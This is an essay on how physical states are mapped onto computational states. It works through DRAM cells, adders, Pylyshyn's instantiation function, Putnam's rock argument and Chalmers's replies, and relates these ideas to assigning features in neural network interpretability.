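# How computational states are mapped onto physical states, and what this means for assigning features to neural activations

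## What does it mean for a physical state to be a computational state?

In physical computation, a physical system such as a calculator, a laptop or, on many views, a brain carries out a computation. Mathematicians define computations abstractly. An algorithm has states and rules for moving between them, but unlike a calculator, it has no mass, charge or location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses the term "the problem of computational implementation" for the problem of explaining how a physical system must relate to an algorithm in order to run it.

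Most answers start with a state mapping, which assigns physical states to computational states. A physical state is a condition of a system described in physical terms, such as the voltage at some point in a circuit. A computational state is a state of an abstract machine or algorithm, such as "register holds 1". The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called his version of the mapping an instantiation function. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how many such mappings a single system allows and what, if anything, makes one of them correct.

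The same question now comes up in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. A researcher who reports that a certain pattern of numbers inside a language model means "this text is in French" is proposing a state mapping, and needs to explain why that mapping is better than the alternatives.

### Grouping and labelling

Each cell of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of an ordinary computer, stores one bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The voltage across the capacitor can take any value in a range, and it drifts as the charge leaks away. To read the cell, the chip first brings a wire to half the supply voltage and then connects the capacitor to it. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, this moves the wire's voltage by perhaps a few tens of millivolts. An amplifier detects whether the voltage went up or down and drives the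 wire to the supply voltage or to zero, so the capacitor's continuous voltage is read as one of two values.

That answer depends on two decisions, a grouping that determines which physical states count as the same and a labelling that determines which computational state each group stands for.

Physical states nearly always have to be grouped, because a physical system usually has uncountably many and an ordinary digital computation has at most countably many. But the physics does not determine how to group them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) develops a workable grouping of voltages in three steps. It starts with a single threshold, with 0 below it and 1 above, which fails because voltages close to the threshold take slow and expensive equipment to classify. It then uses two thresholds, separated by a "forbidden zone" in which a device may read a voltage as 0, 1 or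 neither. Finally, it holds a device's outputs to tighter limits than its inputs, so that a little noise on the wire does not push a valid signal into the zone. As the forbidden zone shows, a state mapping can leave some physical states out.

Grouping voltages into two states doesn't determine which state is labelled 1. In *An Experimental Study of Data Retention Behavior in Modern DRAM Devices*, Liu, Jaiyen and colleagues describe memory chips in which some cells store a 1 as high voltage ("true cells") and others store it as zero voltage ("anti-cells"). Both kinds of cell group voltages in the same way, but their labels are reversed. To save hardware, each amplifier serves two wires, which it drives to opposite voltages, and only one of them has a connection to the outside. The chip therefore reads cells on the other wire with 0 and 1 swapped. Since charge always leaks towards zero voltage,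 a true cell that goes too long without a rewrite loses a stored 1, while an anti-cell loses a stored 0. For this reason, Liu and colleagues ran every test pattern a second time with all its bits inverted.

Someone could discover the two groups of voltages by measuring a single capacitor with a voltmeter, but to discover the labels they would have to follow the wires to the rest of the chip.

### The commuting condition

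Anyone can attach names to voltages. A state mapping becomes a claim about computation only when the names keep in step with what the system does next. Write p for a physical state and F(p) for the state that the physics produces from p after one step. Write f for the state mapping and δ for the rule by which the computation passes from one state to the next. The basic condition is:

f(F(p)) = δ(f(p))

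On the left, the physical state evolves and is then mapped to a computational state, while on the right, the physical state is mapped first and the computational step is then applied. Both routes must end at the same computational state for every physical state that the mapping covers. Mathematicians say that a diagram of the two routes "commutes" when this holds.

A memory cell's computation is to keep its bit, so δ(1) = 1 and δ(0) = 0. Suppose a true cell starts at full voltage. The chip rewrites each cell every 64 milliseconds, and in that time the voltage sags but stays within the group labelled 1, so the physical and computational routes both end at 1. If the chip stops rewriting the cell, the voltage eventually falls into the group labelled 0. The physical route then ends at 0 while the computational route still ends at 1, so under this mapping the cell no longer implements a memory.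 How long this takes has to be measured, and at 45 °C Liu and colleagues observed no cell that lost its bit in under 1.5 seconds.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, follow the same two routes through a machine that adds 01 and 10. The user encodes the two numbers as voltages in two registers, the hardware changes the voltages, and the user decodes the result, which should be 11. In practice nobody works out the abstract route as well, because people use computers to avoid that work. Where the outcome is a quantity, Horsman and colleagues relax the equation and require only that the two results differ by less than some small amount ε, which depends on what the result is for. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) keeps this approximate version and describes the work of satisfying it as debugging, which covers both the device and the way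 its users put problems in and represent the output. So engineers adjust the mapping and the machine together.

Horsman and colleagues note that changing only the decoding can change which computation a system performs. Suppose the adder's users keep their labels for the inputs but swap 0 and 1 on the outputs, so the voltages that used to mean 11 now mean 00. For all inputs whose sum fits into two bits, the device now computes three minus the sum. The hardware has not changed, and both descriptions satisfy the condition, each with its own δ.

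### A two-state automaton

The standard abstract machine in this debate is the finite automaton. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) specifies one by a finite set of internal states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which mean that a machine in state S with input I goes to state S′ and produces output O′.

The smallest interesting example has two states, no inputs, and a rule that alternates between them, so that δ(0) = 1 and δ(1) = 0. An electronic inverter that feeds its output back to its own input after a delay behaves in this way. Its voltage goes from low to high to low again. With the mapping f(low) = 0 and f(high) = 1, the condition needs checking twice:

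- Starting from low, the physics gives high, which maps to 1, and δ(0) = 1.
- Starting from high, the physics gives low, which maps to 0, and δ(1) = 0.

The commuting condition also holds if we reverse the labels, so that low is 1 and high is 0. Starting from low, the physics gives high, which now maps to 0, and δ(1) = 0. The other check also succeeds. In this example, then, the condition fixes the grouping but not the labelling. The choice of labels may matter little here, since the two labellings differ only in the names of the states, but swapping the output labels of the adder produced a different function.

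Chalmers adds to the bare equation the requirement that, for every rule of the automaton, a physical state that maps to S, together with an input that maps to I, must reliably cause a state that maps to S′. This includes rules that the system never uses. The requirement is much stricter than agreement with a record of what the system did on one occasion, and much of the dispute over whether rocks and walls compute depends on this difference. Chalmers also extends the definition to automata whose state is a list of components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The state of a neural network layer has this form.

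### One computation in many systems, many computations in one

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguishes three levels of understanding an information-processing device, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The first is the computational theory, which covers what the device does and why. The register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow, such as that the order of the goods makes no difference and that returning an item cancels its price, together define addition. The second is the choice of a representation and an algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the method of adding from the right and carrying. The third is the hardware, which a state mapping connects to the algorithm.

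Marr stresses that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a cash register. Two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to build a machine that plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the fact that many different physical systems can perform the same computation.

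Underdetermination is the reverse of multiple realizability. One physical system admits several state mappings, to different computations or to the same one, and all of them meet the stated criteria equally well. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but only underdetermination is a worry, because it casts doubt on the claim that a system is performing one particular computation and no other. Multiple realizability is why a program can move from an old laptop to a new one.

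Chalmers accepts that a physical system can implement more than one computation. The machine on his desk was running a text editor and a clock program at once, and any system that implements a complicated automaton also implements many simpler ones. He writes that there is no canonical mapping from an object to "the" computation that it performs. He finds this harmless, because whether a system implements a given computation is still an objective question, and most systems do not implement most computations. This seems right, but it addresses only whether a system implements a particular computation. A researcher who wants to know which of several implemented computations explains the system's behaviour needs something more.

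### Units, features, circuits and interventions

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation, which depends on the input to the network. To compute an activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights. The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. A forward pass is one calculation from input to output.

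Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out a small network of this type to match a logic circuit. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The first two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed a pair of units whose activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). A second pair of units does the same for x₃ and x₄. The state mapping assigns the first pair of units to one variable of the logic circuit, which has the value 1 when the two activations are equal and 0 otherwise:

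| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Activations of the pair | Computational state |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (inputs match) |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 (inputs match) |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 (inputs differ) |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 (inputs differ) |

The mapping again groups and labels physical states. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different states of the network, but the mapping assigns them to the same computational state.

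A feature is a property that a pattern or direction of activations supposedly represents. In the small network, "x₁ and x₂ match" is a feature. In a large model, researchers more often tie a feature to a direction. They choose a fixed vector, multiply each of its entries by the matching entry of the layer's activation vector, and take the sum of these products as the strength of the feature. In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which numbers feed into which) that supposedly produces a certain behaviour.

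Researchers test such claims with interventions, which override a value inside the network and let everything downstream run as usual. Suppose the small network receives the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The first two inputs differ and the last two match. Later layers compare these two results and the final output is positive, which means "the results disagree" under the mapping. If researchers then fix the first pair of units at (0, 0) without changing the input, the output drops to zero, which means "the results agree". The logic circuit gives the same answer when its corresponding variable is set to "inputs match", so the mapping passes this test.

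An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes the replacement value from a run on a different input, such as (1, 1, 0, 0). The theory of causal abstraction defines implementation in terms of matching effects of this kind.

### Known arithmetic, unknown algorithm

Researchers with access to a network's weights can record every activation on any input, change whatever they like, and run the network again. Geiger and colleagues ask what would remain to be done if neuroscientists had such access to brains, and cite many authors who thought a great deal would remain. Marr, for example, remarked that someone who probed single elements of a conventional computer would be unlikely to discover what any of those elements was doing.

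*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) uses Marr's levels to argue that, without some interpretation, we can only point to the network's vectors as its representations and to the forward pass as its algorithm. This description is true, and it satisfies the commuting condition perfectly because it maps every state to itself, but it explains nothing. A useful description of the algorithm ignores some differences between states, and the weights do not specify which differences can be ignored.

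Networks trained on modular addition can compute the same answer through different intermediate vectors. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and keep the remainder after division by n, so 5 + 7 gives 0 when n is 12. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that earlier researchers found, both of which start by placing each number on a circle. Networks using the "clock" method add the two angles, which gives the point on the circle for a + b, while those using the "pizza" method average the two points. All pairs with the same sum land on the same point in a clock, but in a pizza they spread out along a line through the centre of the circle, at a distance from the centre that depends on how far apart a and b are.

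McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plainer networks of one to four layers, and argue that all of them carry out one abstract algorithm, though earlier work counted clocks and pizzas as two. Each unit responds to a set of candidate answers that are close to one another in a suitable sense, and the network combines many such sets until the correct answer stands out. On their view, a clock and a pizza are roughly like two programs that search a graph by the same method but store their data differently.

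Everyone in this disagreement had enough data. They disagree partly about grouping, because they differ on how coarse a description can be and still count as the algorithm. The dispute is also empirical, since the finer descriptions make different predictions about the intermediate vectors, which anyone can check.

### Activations in the role of physical states

An activation is a number that a processor stores as bits, and the bits are voltages under a mapping like the one for the memory cell. Activations are therefore already computational states of the hardware, rather than physical states in the ordinary sense, and interpretability adds a second mapping on top of the first. Engineers chose, documented and tested the first mapping, which takes voltages to numbers. Under it, an activation of 0.7 is the same activation whether its bits are stored in true cells or anti-cells. The second mapping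 takes numbers to features and to the steps of an algorithm. Nobody designed this mapping for a trained network, so researchers have to propose one after training.

Interpretability researchers take the mapping from hardware to activations for granted and start from the activations. In the commuting condition, p then becomes an activation vector and F becomes the arithmetic that produces the next layer. Marr's lowest level, implementation, likewise shifts from the hardware to the network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places artificial neurons and circuits at this level, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* allows the level to be a physical or a software medium.

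The substitution has an advantage for the old philosophical question because it mostly removes the hope that better instruments will distinguish between two mappings that fit equally well. A researcher studying a brain, or even a memory chip, can reasonably have that hope, but in a neural network with open weights, F is known in full and every state can be inspected.

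## What is Pylyshyn's instantiation function?

Nobody can inspect every state of a human mind, but in *Computation and Cognition* (1984) Pylyshyn argues that minds literally compute, and he treats this as an empirical hypothesis. His account of implementation uses two mappings, one on top of the other.

The instantiation function groups physical states into classes and maps each class to a computational state. The semantic function then maps computational states to what they stand for, such as numbers. We need both functions to describe a machine as adding, because addition is a function on numbers. The machine's circuit turns voltages into other voltages, and its program turns numerals, which are symbols for numbers, into other numerals.

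Goel (1991), in *Notationality and the Information Processing Mind*, describes a similar theory, which he credits to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. It also assigns computational states to classes of physical states. Goel adds that when a state refers to a number, the programmer generally decides which number, and the theory does not explain this link.

### A two-bit adder

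Consider an adder with two wires for each input and three for the output, which is enough for the largest sum, 3 + 3 = 6. Suppose that the instantiation function labels any voltage below 0.3 volts as 0 and any voltage above 0.7 volts as 1. This is the adder at work on 1 + 3:

| Part of the adder | Voltages on its wires | Bit string | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.02, 0.96 | 01 | 1 |
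| Second input | 0.91, 0.98 | 11 | 3 |
| Output | 0.94, 0.05, 0.03 | 100 | 4 |

The instantiation function leads from the voltages to the bit strings, and the semantic function leads from the bit strings to the numbers. Write I for the first and S for the second. As before, F is the physics and δ is the rule of the computation, which here turns two bit strings into a third. If p is the physical state of the two inputs, and x and y are bit strings, the adder has to satisfy two conditions:

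I(F(p)) = δ(I(p))

S(δ(x, y)) = S(x) + S(y)

The first is the commuting condition again. The second connects the bit strings to arithmetic. The rule δ works through the columns from the right, as in school addition. In the right-hand column, 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 0, 1 and the carried 1 give 0 and carry 1, so the result is 100. Someone could follow this rule without knowing that the strings stand for numbers.

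We can change either function without changing the other. Suppose we keep the instantiation function but let each bit string stand for a power of two, so that 01 means 2, 11 means 8 and 100 means 16. The device now multiplies. When it takes 01 and 11 and outputs 100, it computes 2 × 8 = 16. It gets all sixteen pairs of inputs right, because multiplying powers of two adds their exponents.

Now suppose we go back to ordinary binary numbers but swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire. The inputs in the table become 10 and 00, or 2 and 0, and the output becomes 011, or 3. With these labels, the device adds its two inputs and then adds 1, again for every pair of inputs. This labelling and the previous one are odd ways to use an adder, but both meet the two conditions once we replace addition with the corresponding new function.

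### Cummins and Egan on adding

The philosopher Robert Cummins starts by asking how a machine like this one can fit the plus function. The function relates numbers, and numbers are not states or events in any physical system.

Cummins answers that an adding machine directly satisfies a function from key presses to displays, rather than addition itself. For example, pressing 2, +, 3 and = makes the display show 5. This function mirrors addition when the key presses and displays are interpreted as numbers. According to Cummins, the machine's adding consists in satisfying a function that mirrors addition in this way.

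Cummins's interpretation maps physical events directly to numbers, whereas Pylyshyn's instantiation function maps them to the symbols that represent those numbers. The symbols matter when we want to know how a machine adds. Two calculators can respond to the same keys with the same displays while one works in binary and the other in decimal, and a mapping from keys to numbers doesn't distinguish them. Cummins explains such differences separately, by analysing a capacity into simpler ones.

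*Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (Dietrich, 1989) builds on that analysis. To explain how a system computes a function F, we break F into a chain of simpler functions that we already understand. We then match the system's successive states to the inputs and outputs of these functions. In the adder, each column corresponds to one function in the chain.

Dietrich also argues that we cannot recognise errors without an interpretation. Suppose a telephone receiver, which turns electrical signals into sound, produced the sound "goodbye" whenever it received the signal for "hello". Described purely as a device that converts one physical pattern into another, it would be behaving regularly. We can call its output a mistake only if we take the signals and sounds to represent words. We therefore need the semantic function to identify errors, but an unexpected output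 can be evidence that either the mapping or the machine is faulty.

The philosopher Frances Egan uses almost the same pair of mappings as Pylyshyn. Her realization function maps groups of physical states to symbols, and her interpretation function maps the symbols to what they represent, which for an adder is numbers. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan observes that on the account of computation behind the adder, a state carries information if and only if some mapping assigns it a content. She also wants to understand how, if at all, assigning content helps explain mental capacities.

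Egan and Pylyshyn disagree about everyday contents, such as "the edge of an object". Egan thinks mathematical contents belong to a computational theory proper, while everyday contents are a gloss that theorists add for their own explanatory purposes. Pylyshyn takes everyday contents at face value. He thinks it is literally true that people come to a lecture because they believe there will be a talk, and he points out that they would have stayed away if they had believed it was cancelled.

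### Semantic differences need physical differences

Contents can explain what a machine does only if something physical carries them. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, therefore requires that each semantic difference a rule uses have its own physical difference in the machine's state, and that this physical difference cause the machine's behavior.

In the adder, the rule for the left-hand column depends on whether the first number includes a two, so some physical property must distinguish numbers with a two from those without. The voltage on the left wire does this, and it also drives the circuit. If someone fitted a row of lights to the case, each copying one wire, the lights would preserve every distinction. But the circuit doesn't respond to the lights, so a mapping from them to bits would fail.

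Pylyshyn also requires the parts of a physical state to correspond to the parts of the expressions in the rule. He argues that no finite list of transitions from one whole state to the next can express the general rule for addition. For the two-bit adder, the list has sixteen lines, one for each pair of inputs. For two 32-bit numbers, it has about 18 quintillion lines, and a list covering numerals of every length would be infinite. The column rule has only eight lines, one for each combination of two bits and a carry, and it works for numerals of any length. But it applies only to states that have a separate part for each digit.

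One might object that the list always exists, because every real machine is finite. Pylyshyn accepts that an ordinary computer can be described truly as a finite automaton and also as a circuit. His complaint, which seems right for calculators, is that these descriptions leave out what machines with different hardware have in common and cannot explain the behaviour as arithmetic.

The requirement rules out the lights and treating each state as an unstructured whole, but it still allows more than one mapping. For example, 0 and 1 could be swapped on every wire, because each semantic difference would still have its own physical difference and the same voltages would still drive the circuit.

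### Which explanations need which level

In class notes from 1998, Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, distinguishes a physical level, a symbolic level and a semantic level. The instantiation function connects the first two and the semantic function connects the last two. He illustrates the levels with nine questions about a calculator, which include these:

| Question | What the answer has to cover |
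|---|---|
| Why is the printing faint and irregular? | Electrical and mechanical parts |
| Why do logarithms of large numbers take longer, when sums of large numbers don't? | The algorithm |
| Why is the logarithm of 1 especially quick? | The algorithm, and whether the answer is already in memory |
| Why is the last digit sometimes off by one? | The size of the registers and the rule for rounding |
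| How does the calculator know the logarithm of a number? | The algorithm, and how its symbols relate to numbers |

Rounding errors fall between the physical and the symbolic levels because they depend on the size of a register in bits. Register size is not a physical property in the ordinary sense, since two calculators made of quite different parts can share it. It isn't part of a particular program either, because it constrains every program on the machine.

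The last question has to be answered at the semantic level, because describing the steps of the algorithm does not show that they yield logarithms. To prove that a program is correct, computer scientists have to describe the machine in terms of the numbers its symbols represent.

The levels help identify which kind of description to look for. For example, a theory of logarithms won't explain why printing is faint. They help less in choosing between two descriptions at the same level, such as two algorithms for the same task.

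### Functional architecture and strong equivalence

To compare algorithms, Pylyshyn starts with a system's functional architecture, which consists of its basic operations and the way it encodes, stores and retrieves information. A computer may do arithmetic in binary with special-purpose operations, while a child carries digits in decimal. If they always produce the same answers, they are weakly equivalent. They are strongly equivalent only if they also use the same algorithm, and what counts as the same algorithm depends on which operations are basic.

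For example, a machine that can retrieve a stored symbol directly by its name can use a method called hash coding to find an entry in a table in roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, which keeps its symbols in a row on a tape, can imitate every step of this method. But each imitated step involves a search along the tape, so the total number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries. Both machines give the same answers, but Pylyshyn would not say that the Turing machine runs the original algorithm directly.

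Pylyshyn calls the choice of basic steps the "level of aggregation" problem, and takes two warnings about it from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem-solving. If the steps are too large, the model may leave the real thinking unexplained inside one of them. If they are too small, each choice looks arbitrary because the description omits the plan behind it.

### Finding the basic steps

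Pylyshyn's *Constraining Functional Architecture*, the fifth chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, proposes ways to find the right size of step. He presents them as provisional and doubts that anyone could list necessary and sufficient conditions for an operation to be basic.

One way to test whether a step is basic is to check whether a person passes through intermediate representational states while carrying it out. If they do, the step isn't basic. Psychologists look for these states by asking people to think aloud as they solve a problem, or by recording their eye movements. They also study errors. Researchers investigating children's subtraction mistakes needed a large number of detailed subprocesses to explain what looked like random, careless slips. However, a lack of reported states is poor evidence that none exist, because people fail to notice some of their own states.

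Another test, complexity equivalence, compares how two processes' use of time or memory varies with the input. Suppose one program takes three fixed-time operations in a row and another does the same job in one. These can count as equivalent, because the first takes longer by the same amount on every input. A loop that repeats more often for longer inputs cannot count as one basic operation, because the time it takes varies. Total times don't matter, since one machine may be faster than another. The test is strict enough to separate two searches that scan the same list in different orders.

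Experiments on people use reaction times as a proxy for the number of steps. A model that printed the correct reaction time next to each answer would not meet the standard of complexity equivalence, because the model itself must take longer on harder inputs by performing more steps. Pylyshyn considers complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

His best-known test is cognitive impenetrability. The architecture is supposed to stay fixed while beliefs and goals change, so that it can help explain their effects. Alcohol or age may alter a basic operation, but new information must not alter it in a way that can be explained only by what the information means.

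Pylyshyn illustrates this with a mysterious box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, but the order reverses after two long-short pairs. A model that reproduces this pattern would be easy to build, but it wouldn't explain how the box works. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, in which a single pulse is E, a double pulse is I, and two long-short pairs are C. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It would disappear without any rewiring if the box transmitted French, so it is a property of the messages and not of the box's architecture.

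Pylyshyn applies the same reasoning to mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, imagine it, attend to one place, and press a button when they could "see" another. People took longer when the places were further apart, and many researchers saw this as evidence that mental images have spatial properties of their own. When Pylyshyn instead asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, the time they took did not increase with distance. If the architecture caused the distance effect, the effect should have appeared in both tasks. More likely, people in the original experiment were reproducing what they knew about looking across a map.

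### Do the tests constrain the mapping?

The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot determine which of two behaviourally equivalent models is correct. Pylyshyn replies that every science faces this problem. With enough ingenuity, someone could reconcile all the observations to date with a flat Earth, but the theory would need repairs after each new observation. Scientists want general laws that don't need such repairs.

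He adds that researchers try to explain some behaviour and use other behaviour as evidence. Linguists try to account for the sentences that people produce, and they use people's judgements about those sentences as evidence of structure. Psychologists can also use reaction times as evidence about a process without treating them as part of its output. Two models that give the same answers may therefore differ in how well they fit this evidence.

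I think this is a good reply, but it supports the choice of algorithm more than the choice of instantiation function. Suppose our adder handles its two columns with identical circuits, each taking two bits and an incoming carry, and a wire fixed at zero volts supplies the first carry. If we swap 0 and 1 everywhere, the eight-line column rule stays the same. For example, the line "0, 0 and a carry of 1 give 1, with nothing to carry" becomes "1, 1 and no carry give 0, carry 1", which was already in the rule. The only change is that the first carry is now 1, which accounts for the extra one in the answer.

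The two descriptions have the same steps in the same order, with the same number of intermediate states and the same timing, so neither complexity equivalence nor a search for intermediate states can distinguish them. Impenetrability doesn't apply to a circuit without beliefs. Plain addition is simpler, but that doesn't settle the choice, because engineers do build adders with a first carry of 1 as a standard way to subtract. To fix the labels, we would have to look outside the adder, perhaps at how a larger system uses it, as Egan (2012) does.

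The tests constrain how physical states can be grouped. If an experiment reveals an intermediate state, an acceptable instantiation function has to distinguish that state, so a coarser mapping that skips it is wrong. The causal requirement similarly excludes groupings that don't match the physical differences that determine what the machine does. Both constraints assume that we are choosing among fairly natural groups of physical states. Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton depends on dropping that assumption.

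None of this was a great problem for Pylyshyn's own project. Psychologists in 1984 knew very little about which brain states carried which symbols, but they could test an algorithm against reaction times without specifying the instantiation function. Interpretability researchers, however, are trying to find that function.

### Why "no connectionist device" would do

Pylyshyn did not expect to find an instantiation function for neural networks, which researchers in the 1980s called connectionist devices. He ends *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols* by saying that "No connectionist device, however complex, will do" as an account of cognition.

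Pylyshyn expected the mind to be massively parallel, and remarked that even the memory of an ordinary computer needs much simultaneous activity. But he objected to units that only send one another activations with no meaning in the domain of our thoughts and perceptions. States made of such activations would lack the parts that a rule like column addition needs.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied to this way of thinking in 1988. He agreed that single units often have no everyday meaning, but held that patterns of activity across many units do have one. He argued that the exact laws of a network concern its units, and that rules about symbols describe the network only approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. If so, a network can behave as though it followed a rule without a mechanism that mirrors the rule's structure.

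Smolensky also described a way to store structured symbols in a network, known as the tensor product representation. It assigns one vector to each symbol and another to each position, multiplies every entry of the one by every entry of the other, and adds up the results for all the positions. Let the vectors for the digits 0 and 1 be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vectors for the left and right positions be (1, 1) and (1, −1). Four units can then hold any two-bit string:

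| Bit string | Activations of units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|
| 00 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 01 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |
| 10 | 1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 11 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |

No single unit holds the left digit. Unit 3, for instance, has an activation of 1 for both 01 and 10. But half the sum of units 3 and 4 always equals the left digit, and half their difference (unit 3 minus unit 4) always equals the right one. Each digit therefore has its own direction in activation space, although both digits share the same units.

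Pylyshyn's ally Jerry Fodor, with Brian McLaughlin, argued in 1990 that this does not meet Pylyshyn's requirement. By their argument, the digits cannot cause anything because, unlike the letters of a printed word on a page, they are not physically present in the four activations.

I don't think this succeeds. If a unit in the next layer has weights of one half on units 3 and 4 and zero on the others, its activation depends only on the string's left digit. The sum is a less obvious physical property than the voltage on a wire, but it distinguishes the same cases as the rule and affects what happens next.

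If the next layer did not use that sum, the digit would be like the lights on the adder's case, which an observer can read but which have no effect on the computation. So whether a network meets the requirement depends on its weights. Networks have since learned many tasks that Pylyshyn would have described with rules and symbols, including arithmetic. It is reasonable to check whether these networks meet his requirement, but the requirement gives no reason to expect that all of them will fail.

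## Can every physical system be mapped onto every computation?

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so the theorem covers almost everything, including rocks.

Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view, which he had helped to found, that having a mind depends on a system's organisation and not on its material. If that organisation is a computation, and a rock carries out every computation, then either rocks have minds or functionalism is false. The proof is also a problem for more modest claims, because citing the computation a brain performs explains very little about what the brain does if a rock performs the same computation.

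### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the proof at length. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps, the automaton goes through ABABABA. The rock matches it as follows:

1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals of one minute each.
2. Collect all the exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and call the collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇.
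3. Group s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ together as a, and group s₂, s₄ and s₆ together as b.
4. Map a to A and b to B.

During these seven minutes the rock goes through the sequence abababa, which the mapping turns into ABABABA. Other automata need only a different grouping of the rock's states. For an automaton that cycles through three states, s₁, s₄ and s₇ form the first group, s₂ and s₅ the second, and s₃ and s₆ the third.

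The proof assumes that the rock is never in the same physical state twice. If a state from the first minute recurred in the second, it would belong to both a and b, and the mapping would give it two labels. Putnam argues that no state recurs because radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every open system and keep changing it. Chalmers thinks such signals might sometimes cancel out, but he grants the assumption because the result would be striking even if it held only for systems that never repeat a state.

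Putnam also assumes that physical change is continuous, and uses this to argue that a causes b. Someone who knew the rock's exact state at one moment, and everything that reached it from outside afterwards, could work out which state came next.

### A wall that runs a word processor

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), the text of a 1990 address, the philosopher John Searle gives a similar example. He claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern among its moving molecules has the same structure as the program. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, points out that Searle offers no further defence of this, though the philosopher Jack Copeland later supplied a proof. Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His more basic objection is that a computational state,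 unlike a mass or a charge, is not a physical property. On his view, a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as one, whereas a carburettor is defined by the physical effect it produces.

### States the rock never entered

Chalmers replies that an implementation requires that if the system were in state a, however it got there, state b would follow. The rock meets only the weaker condition that whenever it was in a during those seven minutes, b followed. It fails the stronger requirement in two ways.

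The rock's actual transitions were not reliable. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven labelled collections. Putnam's argument about causes doesn't solve this, because he assumes that everything that will reach the rock during the next minute is given. Chalmers considers that assumption about as trivial as fixing the rock's next state and then noting that it is fixed.

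Putnam's method also matches only a trace, the record of one run, so it leaves out any states the run doesn't reach. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, with the rules that C leads to D and D leads to A. A run that starts from A never reaches C or D, so the method assigns them no physical states. We could assign them unused states of the rock, but we would have no reason to expect that a rock in the state assigned to C would move to the one assigned to D.

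Putnam anticipated an objection based on what would have happened under other conditions. He replied that such claims rest on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. That reply works against some theories of causation, but Chalmers needs no measure of similarity because he requires only that the transition between states be lawful, as gravity is. A regularity that held only from 12:00 to 12:07 on one day, because of unusual conditions, would not count as a law.

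### A clock and a dial

Chalmers showed that this reply is not decisive, although many philosophers had treated it as decisive for a time. He adds two components to the physical system, a clock and a dial. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The dial stays in whatever position someone puts it in, and marks on a rock could serve as one.

Here is a mapping for the automaton with four states, in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A:

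| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

As the clock advances, the system moves one column to the right and stays in the same row, so each label is followed by the one the automaton requires. If the dial is at 1, the system never enters the second row, but it would have gone from C to D if someone had set the dial to 2. The transitions are reliable because the clock is reliable. The last column still needs a successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states.

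Chalmers therefore concedes that every system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without inputs. This is nearly as bad as Putnam's theorem. Sprevak (2012) remarks in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that almost any system of interest already has both, and that adding a wristwatch would give both to a system that lacks them.

The concession has limited consequences because automata without inputs have very little structure. Each state has exactly one successor, so every run is a single path that ends in a loop, which is too simple to describe a mind or even a vending machine.

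### Adding inputs

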